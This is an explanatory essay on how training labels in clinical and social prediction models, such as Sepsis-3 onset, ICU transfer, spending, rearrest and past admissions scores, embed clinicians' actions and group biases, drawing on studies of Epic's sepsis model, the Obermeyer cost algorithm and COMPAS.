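Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, tested whether the Sepsis-3 onset time is a good moment to prompt treatment. They wrote vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours).

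A model that predicted the onset perfectly and prompted treatment at that time would therefore be seven hours late by these clinicians' standards. If the onset times were comparable, moving the labels six hours earlier, as in the PhysioNet data, would close most of the gap on average, but a fixed shift can't correct for how the gap varies between patients.

Clinicians reading a vignette have no other patients waiting and no pharmacy to chase, and they know that someone chose the case for a reason. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey can't show how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to patients who turned out not to need them. Eight is also a small number of cases, however many people read them. A recommended treatment time excludes the practical delay between deciding and treating, but it still depends on the clinician's threshold for acting, which in this survey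 differed with specialty and years of experience.

According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, a summary of research at a single medical centre, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 84.8% of sepsis cases. This gives some support to the survey responses, which probably reflect actual care.

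Weissman and colleagues conclude that models should predict outcomes that match bedside decisions. This would probably make the prompts more timely, but it would also make the label more explicitly a record of clinicians' judgement. A developer who wanted to improve on that judgement would still need another source of information.

### Transfers and drugs as endpoints

Training labels for early-warning models of general deterioration usually mark the period before a transfer or a treatment as positive. For eCARTv5, a moment is positive if the patient dies on the ward or moves directly from the ward to the ICU within the next 24 hours. At least three-quarters of the admissions with a positive label must have included a transfer, because the 901,491 admissions used for development included about 32,300 with a transfer and about 10,600 in which the patient died anywhere in the hospital. The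 recorded time of death also depends on when staff acted, because Churpek and colleagues used the time of the last recorded vital sign.

They argue that a score for deterioration from any cause can find more kinds of patient than a score for a single condition such as sepsis, and transfer is an event all those patients may share. They acknowledge that they could not tell expected transfers from unexpected ones. A planned move at the start of the day shift and an emergency at 3 am therefore get the same label.

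Tweedy and colleagues list the number of patients in the ICU and its staffing among the influences on transfer. Their stricter definition for children does not address the timing of the transfers it keeps, because their models still predict from fixed points between 1 and 24 hours before the transfer. The researchers chose the 24-hour point partly so that staff could move children when the hospital is well staffed. That is a sensible aim, but it also shows that transfer times depend on staffing.

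Tweedy and colleagues had excluded 241 transfers without serious deterioration from their test data. When they put these back as a check, the AUROC 24 hours ahead stayed at 0.91, but this leaves open how well the model can tell a necessary transfer from a precautionary one. If the added stays counted as negatives, as the definition implies, they made up only about 1% of all negatives. Even if the model had scored every one of them above every child who deteriorated, the AUROC would still have been about 0.90. The area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms, fell from 0.22 to 0.18.

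In intensive care itself, developers need a different event. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) counts a case as positive if the patient died early or was started on a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They included the drug because predicting death alone would miss patients who deteriorated but survived thanks to treatment. That reason is fair, but the resulting label mostly records vasopressor use. Of 19,665 positive cases, 17,988 involved a vasopressor without death, 669 involved death without a vasopressor, and 1,008 involved both.

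The model uses the first 24 hours of an ICU stay to predict what happens in the next 48. To keep the two periods apart, Jandoubi and Akhloufi excluded anyone who died or received a vasopressor on the first day. If two patients' blood pressure starts to fall at hour 20, the one whose doctor starts the drug at hour 23 is excluded, while the one whose doctor starts it at hour 25 becomes a positive case. The exclusion properly keeps the treatment being predicted out of the model's inputs, but it also makes inclusion in the training data depend on how quickly doctors respond. Jandoubi and Akhloufi acknowledge that vasopressor use varies with treatment decisions and local protocols, and say that readers should interpret the model's AUROC of 0.90 with the make-up of the outcome in mind.

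A more expensive alternative is to have doctors read the charts. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues wanted to predict which treatments a deteriorating patient needs. They argue that without such a review "models can only learn to mimic the status quo". They used about 4,000 admissions in which an earlier version of eCART had flagged the patient as high risk. Physicians first judged whether the patient was really deteriorating, and found that this was true in 2,480 admissions. They then recorded the treatments that would have been lifesaving, even if the patient had died before receiving them.

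The models then predicted these needs from the data available when the score first flagged the patient, so the label's date no longer depended on how quickly the doctor responded. Performance varied by treatment, with AUROCs mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. The reviewers were not fully independent of the original care, since they read notes written after treatment had started, and nearly all the patients had eventually received the treatments the reviewers listed. The sample also leaves out patients the score failed to flag. The reviewers chose treatments that would have been appropriate at the time of the flag, but they did not try to decide the best time to start each one.

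## Inputs that reveal what people already suspected

In the hours before the recorded onset of sepsis, hospital records often contain signs that staff were already worried. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. Both orders go into the records, where a model can use them as inputs. If the patient meets the definition of sepsis an hour later, the model appears to have predicted it. This is label leakage, in which inputs reveal the label because they record the human suspicion or action that produced it.

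Leakage alone can produce an impressive score. Suppose that doctors order a lactate test before the recorded onset for 80% of patients who develop sepsis, and for 10% of everyone else. A trivial model gives a score of 1 to patients with an order and 0 to the rest. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

0.80 × 0.90 + ½ × (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.85.

The first term covers pairs in which only the septic patient has an order, and the bracket covers ties. This model uses no information about patients' physical condition. Until a doctor orders the test, every patient scores 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, so a hospital using the model would get alerts only about patients a doctor was already investigating.

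Researchers also use the term "label leakage" for a cruder problem. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict an outcome of a hospital stay from that stay's diagnosis codes, which staff finalise only after discharge. A model that predicts death in hospital might, for example, use the code for brain death as an input. Developers can catch this by checking when each input became available. That check would not catch a lactate order, which was in the record at the time of the prediction but is a problem because the doctor who would receive the alert placed it.

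Deleting the orders from the inputs only partly solves the problem, because a lactate result exists only if someone ordered the test. Filling the gaps with estimates also doesn't fully hide which tests staff ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a separate model that estimates missing blood results, but acknowledges that the main model still has partial access to the pattern of measurement.

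### How much the orders alone can predict

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well test results and the timing of test orders predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in a single year. For each type of test, one model used the results of two consecutive tests and whether they were abnormal. Another ignored the results and used the hour and day of each order and the time between the two orders. Both models also used age, sex and race.

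This comparison covered the 210 types of test with enough repeat orders. For 36 of them, neither the results nor the timing improved on age, sex and race as predictors of survival. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the other 174 (68%). When Agniel and colleagues predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests.

White blood cell counts, which doctors often use to look for infection, show how this can happen:

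| Normal count | Alive after three years | Abnormal count | Alive after three years (low count, high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0%, 91.4% |
| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4%, 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4%, 95.3% |

A patient with a normal count at 4 am was more likely to die than one with an abnormal count at 4 pm, because doctors rarely test healthy people in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was an inpatient explained only part of the link between the hour of the test and survival. Having had a particular test was significantly related to survival for 233 of 272 tests, and for 22 of those, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

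Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with one kind of test in each, so the 68% doesn't carry over to a model with hundreds of inputs. Part of the hour's predictive value could be biological, as with vital signs.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, went further and left out test results altogether. They trained models on hospital charges, which list the services that staff provided. The charges for a heart attack patient might include two troponin tests (for a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), a chest X-ray and an aspirin tablet, but not the troponin level or the patient's blood pressure. The data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. The models used the charges from the first calendar day, along with demographic details and information available at admission, such as whether it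 was an emergency. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues then compared their AUROCs with published results from models that had used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results:

| Outcome | Charges and admission details | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is uneven. The full-record models used data from only two hospitals and about 216,000 patients, so the charges models had far more examples. But the full-record models had 24 hours of data for each patient, whereas a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm contributed half an hour of charges to the charges models.

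Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should beat their charges-only results before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. They also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model still predicts a high risk because the doctor ordered the test, and the doctor may then start looking for whatever the model seems to have detected.

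Their results don't show how much the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions. Doctors order more for sicker patients, so the charges contain much of the same information as the vital signs, and two models could reach similar scores using different information. A more direct test is to measure how well a model predicts before anyone has ordered anything.

### The first Epic sepsis model

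Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. This first version was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a risk score and uses a penalty to keep the weights small. Its inputs included antibiotics, and it produced a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis under either of two official US definitions. They used the model's highest score for each hospitalisation, because an alert goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold. They then repeated the calculation with progressively earlier cut-off times. The earliest excluded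 every score produced after the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

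The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, which are useless as a warning. Before the first sign of treatment, the model did no better than chance. It flagged roughly a fifth of patients, whether or not they developed sepsis, so about 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, the same share as among all patients.

The result depended on which orders marked the cut-off. Discarding scores after a blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while discarding those after a fluid order reduced it only to 0.61. Kamran and colleagues point out that doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the order is especially revealing. But the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fluid cut-off removed few scores. Fluid orders appeared in only 29% of sepsis cases, typically a few minutes after the patient had met the criteria.

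### Less information or less leakage?

A model could also do worse at an earlier time because it has less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate this effect from leakage in two ways.

The researchers divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by how many orders they had at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model did worse when given only data from before treatment than when given data up to the time the sepsis criteria were met. The drop appeared even among patients with plenty of orders, so a shortage of early data can't be the whole explanation. But the gap shrank as the number of orders rose, which suggests that the amount of data mattered. Even within each group, the later cut-off gave the model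 more data than the earlier one.

They also built a baseline model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. It should have had much less leakage to lose:

| Model | Before the sepsis criteria | Before the first sign of treatment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Baseline without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

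If the baseline's fall measures the effect of having earlier, sparser data, that effect accounts for more than half of the Epic model's fall. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model gained from clinicians' orders. It may be too high, because blood test results soon follow the order and contain real information about the patient. The Epic model could lose those results when the cut-off moved earlier, while the baseline had never used them.

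The length of the observation window matters too. Patients who developed sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, whereas the others stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. At three scores an hour, a patient with sepsis has about 15 chances of a high score, compared with 258 for a patient without sepsis if scores are counted until discharge. If the scores were independent random numbers, the patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum 15 times in 273, or about 5% of the time. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be much smaller, but it could explain how a model ends up slightly below 0.5. It would also affect the baseline.

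Kamran and colleagues attribute the fall to both causes, and their data support that. The cause makes little difference to the hospital, since the scores did not help before doctors acted. A developer needs to know the cause, because removing antibiotics from the inputs would reduce leakage but would not supply the information missing from the first few hours.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A health system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

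Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used Sepsis-3 as the outcome and then repeated the test with scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The second version's AUROC barely fell:

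| Health system | Before the Sepsis-3 criteria | Before the first sign of clinician recognition |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Part of the improvement in AUROC from 0.47 to at least 0.80 comes from a difference in the patients studied rather than from the new model. Kamran and colleagues studied admitted patients, whereas Wong and colleagues also included people who came to the emergency department and went home. At two of the four health systems, half of the encounters lasted about five hours or less. People with minor problems are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis, so including them raises the AUROC.

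It is fairer to compare the two versions on the same patients. The original ran silently and scored 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, lower than the new version at every site. It also did worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. The new version is therefore better, and most of its measured accuracy doesn't depend on scores from after the first order.

A change in inputs may be part of the reason. Wong and colleagues suggest that using antibiotics as a predictor contributed to the original's poor performance, and they describe the new version as addressing earlier concerns about its methods. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version's inputs include medication administration and procedures, so the new version can still use some staff actions.

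The results of the four-system evaluation may look better than they should for two reasons. First, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice not to use scores from a patient's first hour if there was no complete blood count yet, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Second, every first-hour score that remained depended on a blood test that somebody had ordered. Wong and colleagues did not count these tests, which are often routine, as a sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, but the order can still reflect concern.

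The new model was also sending alerts during the evaluation. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders count toward the Sepsis-3 definition, and if the patient then meets it, the alert is scored as correct. Wong and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the proportion of patients with sepsis stayed close to earlier rates and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original model. But that proportion could stay the same even if the alerts changed which patients got the label, or when.

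### When the definition already contains the orders

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the second version without showing its scores to clinicians. They evaluated it on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, after training it locally on Sepsis-3 labels, and compared three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | What sets the onset time | Share with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
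|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Dutta and colleagues then discarded predictions made after certain orders. With blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off, AUROC did not drop for Sepsis-3 or Adult Sepsis Event, and it dropped slightly for SEP-1. The unchanged AUROC for Sepsis-3 is weak evidence that there was almost no leakage, because the main analysis only uses predictions from before the onset, and a culture or antibiotics already sets the onset time in their version of Sepsis-3. The cut-off therefore removes few further predictions. SEP-1 does not take its onset time from the orders, so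 the cut-off removes more, which is consistent with the small drop.

The lactate order had a much larger effect. For Sepsis-3, keeping only the predictions made before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.24 to 0.38. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.14 fall in AUROC, although leakage may not have caused the fall.

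A change in the patients being compared would move both figures in the observed directions. If the analysis kept only encounters with a lactate order, it would drop most people with minor problems. The remaining patients would be harder to tell apart, which lowers the AUROC. A larger share would have sepsis, which raises the precision-recall figure, because even random scores achieve a figure roughly equal to that share. The same evaluation shows a similar pattern, without any lactate cut-off, among patients admitted through the emergency department. In that group, 10% had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.75 and the precision-recall figure was 0.26.

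Wong and colleagues included patients with no sign of recognition in their analysis and used the ordinary onset time for them. In their data, stopping at the first lactate order lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 at any site. The fall to 0.75 probably has more to do with which patients remained than with leakage, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

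These evaluations mostly judged the model by a single score per patient, usually the highest. But a nurse or doctor receives alerts one at a time and has to decide whether each is worth acting on. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared per-patient and per-prediction evaluation using 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They tested the second version of Epic's model without local retraining, and clinicians did not see the scores.

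The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. For each hour of a stay, the prediction-level analysis compared the highest score of the past two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | One score per patient | Repeated predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
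| Positive predictions that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level figure does not count false alerts that a patient receives long before developing sepsis. It also looks better because patients without sepsis had short stays (a median of 4.7 hours), which left little time for a false alert. In Kamran and colleagues' data, patients without sepsis had long stays, so the same scoring method could have made the model look worse.

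Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for a few hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later alert when the patient really is about to develop sepsis.

Other prediction-level results for the second version are better. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both groups had retrained the model locally. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, so the model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis early on, when it is more common. In their data, 72% of cases began within the first 12 hours.

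Tuttle and colleagues kept predictions made after clinicians had acted, so their 0.62 does not measure leakage. Kamran and colleagues also found 0.62 for the first version before patients met the sepsis criteria, but the match is a coincidence. None of the four evaluations combined hour-by-hour scoring with a cut-off at the first human action. That combination would come closest to measuring what an alert adds at the bedside.

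There is little evidence on whether either version helps patients. Kamran and colleagues cite research that found clinicians gave antibiotics no sooner when they used the original. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts began. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were watching more closely for sepsis may have recorded milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment had not improved.

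### What an earlier cut-off cannot remove

Stopping at the first order reduced the second version's accuracy only slightly at the four health systems, but that order is a late sign of suspicion. A nurse uneasy about a patient may check vital signs more often before calling a doctor, and each extra reading goes into the record. Agniel and colleagues cite research that found cardiac arrest was more likely in patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often. A model could use that pattern well before anyone orders a culture, and the cut-off would not exclude it.

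The cut-off also doesn't change the label. Sepsis-3 still requires a culture and antibiotics, so the analysis left out any sepsis that was never treated, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors eventually recognise and treat 80 of them. One model flags those 80 several hours before the first order. Another flags all 100 just as early. Neither model uses the doctors' orders, so both pass the test for leakage. But the labels mark only the treated patients as having sepsis, so the second model's 20 extra correct flags count as false alarms and lower its score.

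## Spending, arrests and past evaluations used as labels

Labels that mark only treated patients can make a group look healthier than it is, as in the earlier example of group B, whose illnesses staff often missed. Something similar can happen wherever the people who create the records serve, search or favour some groups more than others. This unequal treatment then leads to differences in predicted need, risk or merit, even if the model predicts its label accurately for everyone.

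### Spending as a measure of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

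The algorithm's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

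Both results can hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, because everyone in the data was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

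In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) define a label caused by the state as unbiased if it does not depend on group membership among people in the same state. Spending does not meet this definition because it differs by race among people who are equally ill. They also show that trying to improve a model on a biased label, such as by fitting a separate model for each group, can introduce unfairness with respect to the state.

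Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much the disparity affected access to the programme. They compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

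That figure measures the disparity better than it forecasts what a new model would do. The simulation only swapped patients of different races, so a very ill White patient below the threshold could not displace anyone. It also used patients' actual illness in the year being predicted, which is data no model would have in advance.

### What other labels changed

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models of their own, each with a different label, on two-thirds of the data. On the remaining third, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores and calculated how much of each outcome those patients accounted for:

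| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, although neither model used race. That group then accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness. The two models were almost equally good at predicting avoidable costs, which are probably closest to what the programme can prevent.

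There is a reasonable case for predicting costs, since saving money is one aim of these programmes. A Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes mainly prevent acute crises and increase spending on primary care and help at home, so they reduce only some costs. Even a manager who cared only about money might therefore prefer avoidable costs as the label, rather than total costs.

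Doctors had the final say on many enrolments, but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

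A count of chronic conditions is still not a verified label, because it includes only conditions that somebody has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count understates how ill they are, and the true disparity could be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured. The study's blood pressure and laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients whom staff tested.

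### Arrest as a label for offending

Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses these tools before trial. Nobody has a full record of who reoffends, so developers train the tools on records of rearrest, reconviction or return to prison instead.

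An arrest depends on the police as well as the person arrested. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that White people in the United States are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs. Yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

Such patterns can enter a score through past arrests, which are a common input. Suppose that in two neighbourhoods of equal size, half of the residents commit a minor offence each year, and that offending one year says nothing about the next. Police arrest 10% of offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, so the yearly arrest rates are 5% and 15%. Of the people with an arrest last year, three-quarters live in the second neighbourhood. Their chance of another arrest this year is

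0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 12.5%,

compared with 9.7% for people without one. A model that sees only last year's arrests will therefore score the first set of people as riskier, although everyone has the same 50% chance of offending. The model needs no information about race or address to do this, and it happens even if nobody uses the scores to direct patrols.

### How much error would overturn a fairness finding?

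In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, examined COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had classified a larger share of Black than White defendants as high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had classified a larger share of White than Black defendants as low risk. Critics replied that a high-risk classification was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Everyone in this argument treated rearrest as the true outcome, including the researchers who later proved that an imperfect tool can't generally satisfy both standards when rearrest rates differ. Many people concluded that the gap in error rates was a side effect of the difference in rearrest rates.

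Fogliato and colleagues asked how the findings would change if some defendants had reoffended without an arrest. They call these people hidden recidivists, and write α for their share of a group. Nobody knows what scores they received, so the method calculates the range of possible results. Let F be the share of the group who were classified as high risk and had no rearrest, and N the share who had no rearrest. The true false positive rate, which is the proportion of non-offenders classified as high risk, must lie between

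(F − α)/(N − α) and F/(N − α).

The lower limit applies if COMPAS classified all the hidden recidivists as high risk, and the upper limit if it classified them all as low risk.

For White defendants, the recorded false positive rate was 23%, and the tool missed 48% of those who were rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues set α at 12%, which makes the White reoffending rate equal to the recorded Black rate. The table applies their formulas to 1,000 White defendants, of whom 390 were rearrested, roughly as in the Broward County data. Of the other 610, 120 are hidden recidivists.

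| How COMPAS classified the 120 | Non-offenders classified as high risk | Reoffenders classified as low risk | High-risk classifications that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No hidden recidivists) | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All high risk | 4% | 37% | 94% |
| Like defendants with a rearrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| Like defendants without a rearrest | 23% | 55% | 67% |
| All low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |

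Equal reoffending rates do not remove the gap that ProPublica found. In every row, the first figure is lower, the second is higher, or both, and either change widens the gap. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that most ways of dividing up the hidden recidivists would make the disparities larger than those recorded.

The critics' finding is less robust. If the tool classified any of the hidden recidivists as high risk, high-risk White defendants were more likely to reoffend than the records show, and their apparent equality with high-risk Black defendants disappears. An α of only 2% could raise the reoffending rate among high-risk White defendants by up to six percentage points.

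These results assume that there are no false arrests and that every Black defendant who reoffends is rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues call both assumptions implausible, but they show how to drop the second, and α can also be read as the extra hidden reoffending among White defendants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces their limits with a more general computational method and warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. The 12% figure is also hypothetical, because arrest records don't show how many people reoffended without being arrested.

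### Is arrest a better label for violent crime?

Some researchers accept these objections for drug offences but argue that arrests for violence follow offending fairly closely. Black people accounted for 13% of the US population but 33% of arrests for nonfatal violent crime in 2018 (Beck, 2021, *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*). That gap could come from policing, offending or both.

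*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the evidence for the argument. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested, and victims' reports do not depend on whether police made an arrest. Several analyses of crimes known to police found that Black violent offenders were less likely than White ones to be arrested. Police also have much less discretion over arrests for violent crimes than for minor ones.

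Fogliato and colleagues then tested the argument on police records from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, covering about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, mainly because police forces dealing with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests per crime. The researchers suggest that these forces may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents with a history of over-policing may be less willing to cooperate.

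Arrest data may overstate Black people's share of drug offending and slightly understate their share of robbery and assault. A tool trained on rearrest for any offence is affected by both distortions, and most arrests in existing data are for lower-level offences. Restricting the label to violent arrests probably reduces the racial distortion, but leaves far fewer positive cases to learn from.

Fogliato and colleagues doubt that arrest is a reliable label even for violence. Arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence, so a tool may severely underestimate the risk for people whose crimes rarely lead to arrest, such as sex offenders. Their data also leave out crimes that nobody reported to police. When they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of race on arrest changed size and even direction depending on which crimes they included. Similarly, an earlier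 analysis by Lantz and Wenger found that arrest was less likely across all incidents when the offender was Black, but when Black and White people had offended together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders.

### Past evaluations of applicants

In hiring and admissions, developers often have no measure of merit except past evaluators' opinions of applicants. Those opinions can be unfair. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name, and those with names suggesting the applicant was Black received significantly fewer callbacks. A model trained to predict such callbacks would be more accurate if it used signs of race.

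Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much of a known bias a model picks up. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as correct, then added a bias by raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5. The experiment therefore does not show that the admissions officers were biased, and other results in the paper suggest they were not.

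A language model converted each applicant's essays, CV, references and transcripts into about 1,000 numbers, called an embedding, and Isley and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the biased scores from them. They left out gender, but the embeddings revealed it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. They then made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues. Their theory predicts that the male version will score higher by

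−0.67 + 0.912 × 2b.

In this formula, 2b is the advantage they had added for men, and 0.912 measures how strongly the embedding reveals the gender of each version. The measured gaps matched the formula almost exactly. The same application scored higher when presented as a man's than as a woman's, by about 1.2 points with b at 1 and about 3.9 points with b at 2.5.

Isley and colleagues say that models can inherit and amplify bias. Measured in points, this model reproduced about nine-tenths of the bias and did not amplify it. The effect on admissions was more severe. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero at the highest level of bias. Predicted scores usually vary less than real ones, so the same gap in points can move more people across a cut-off.

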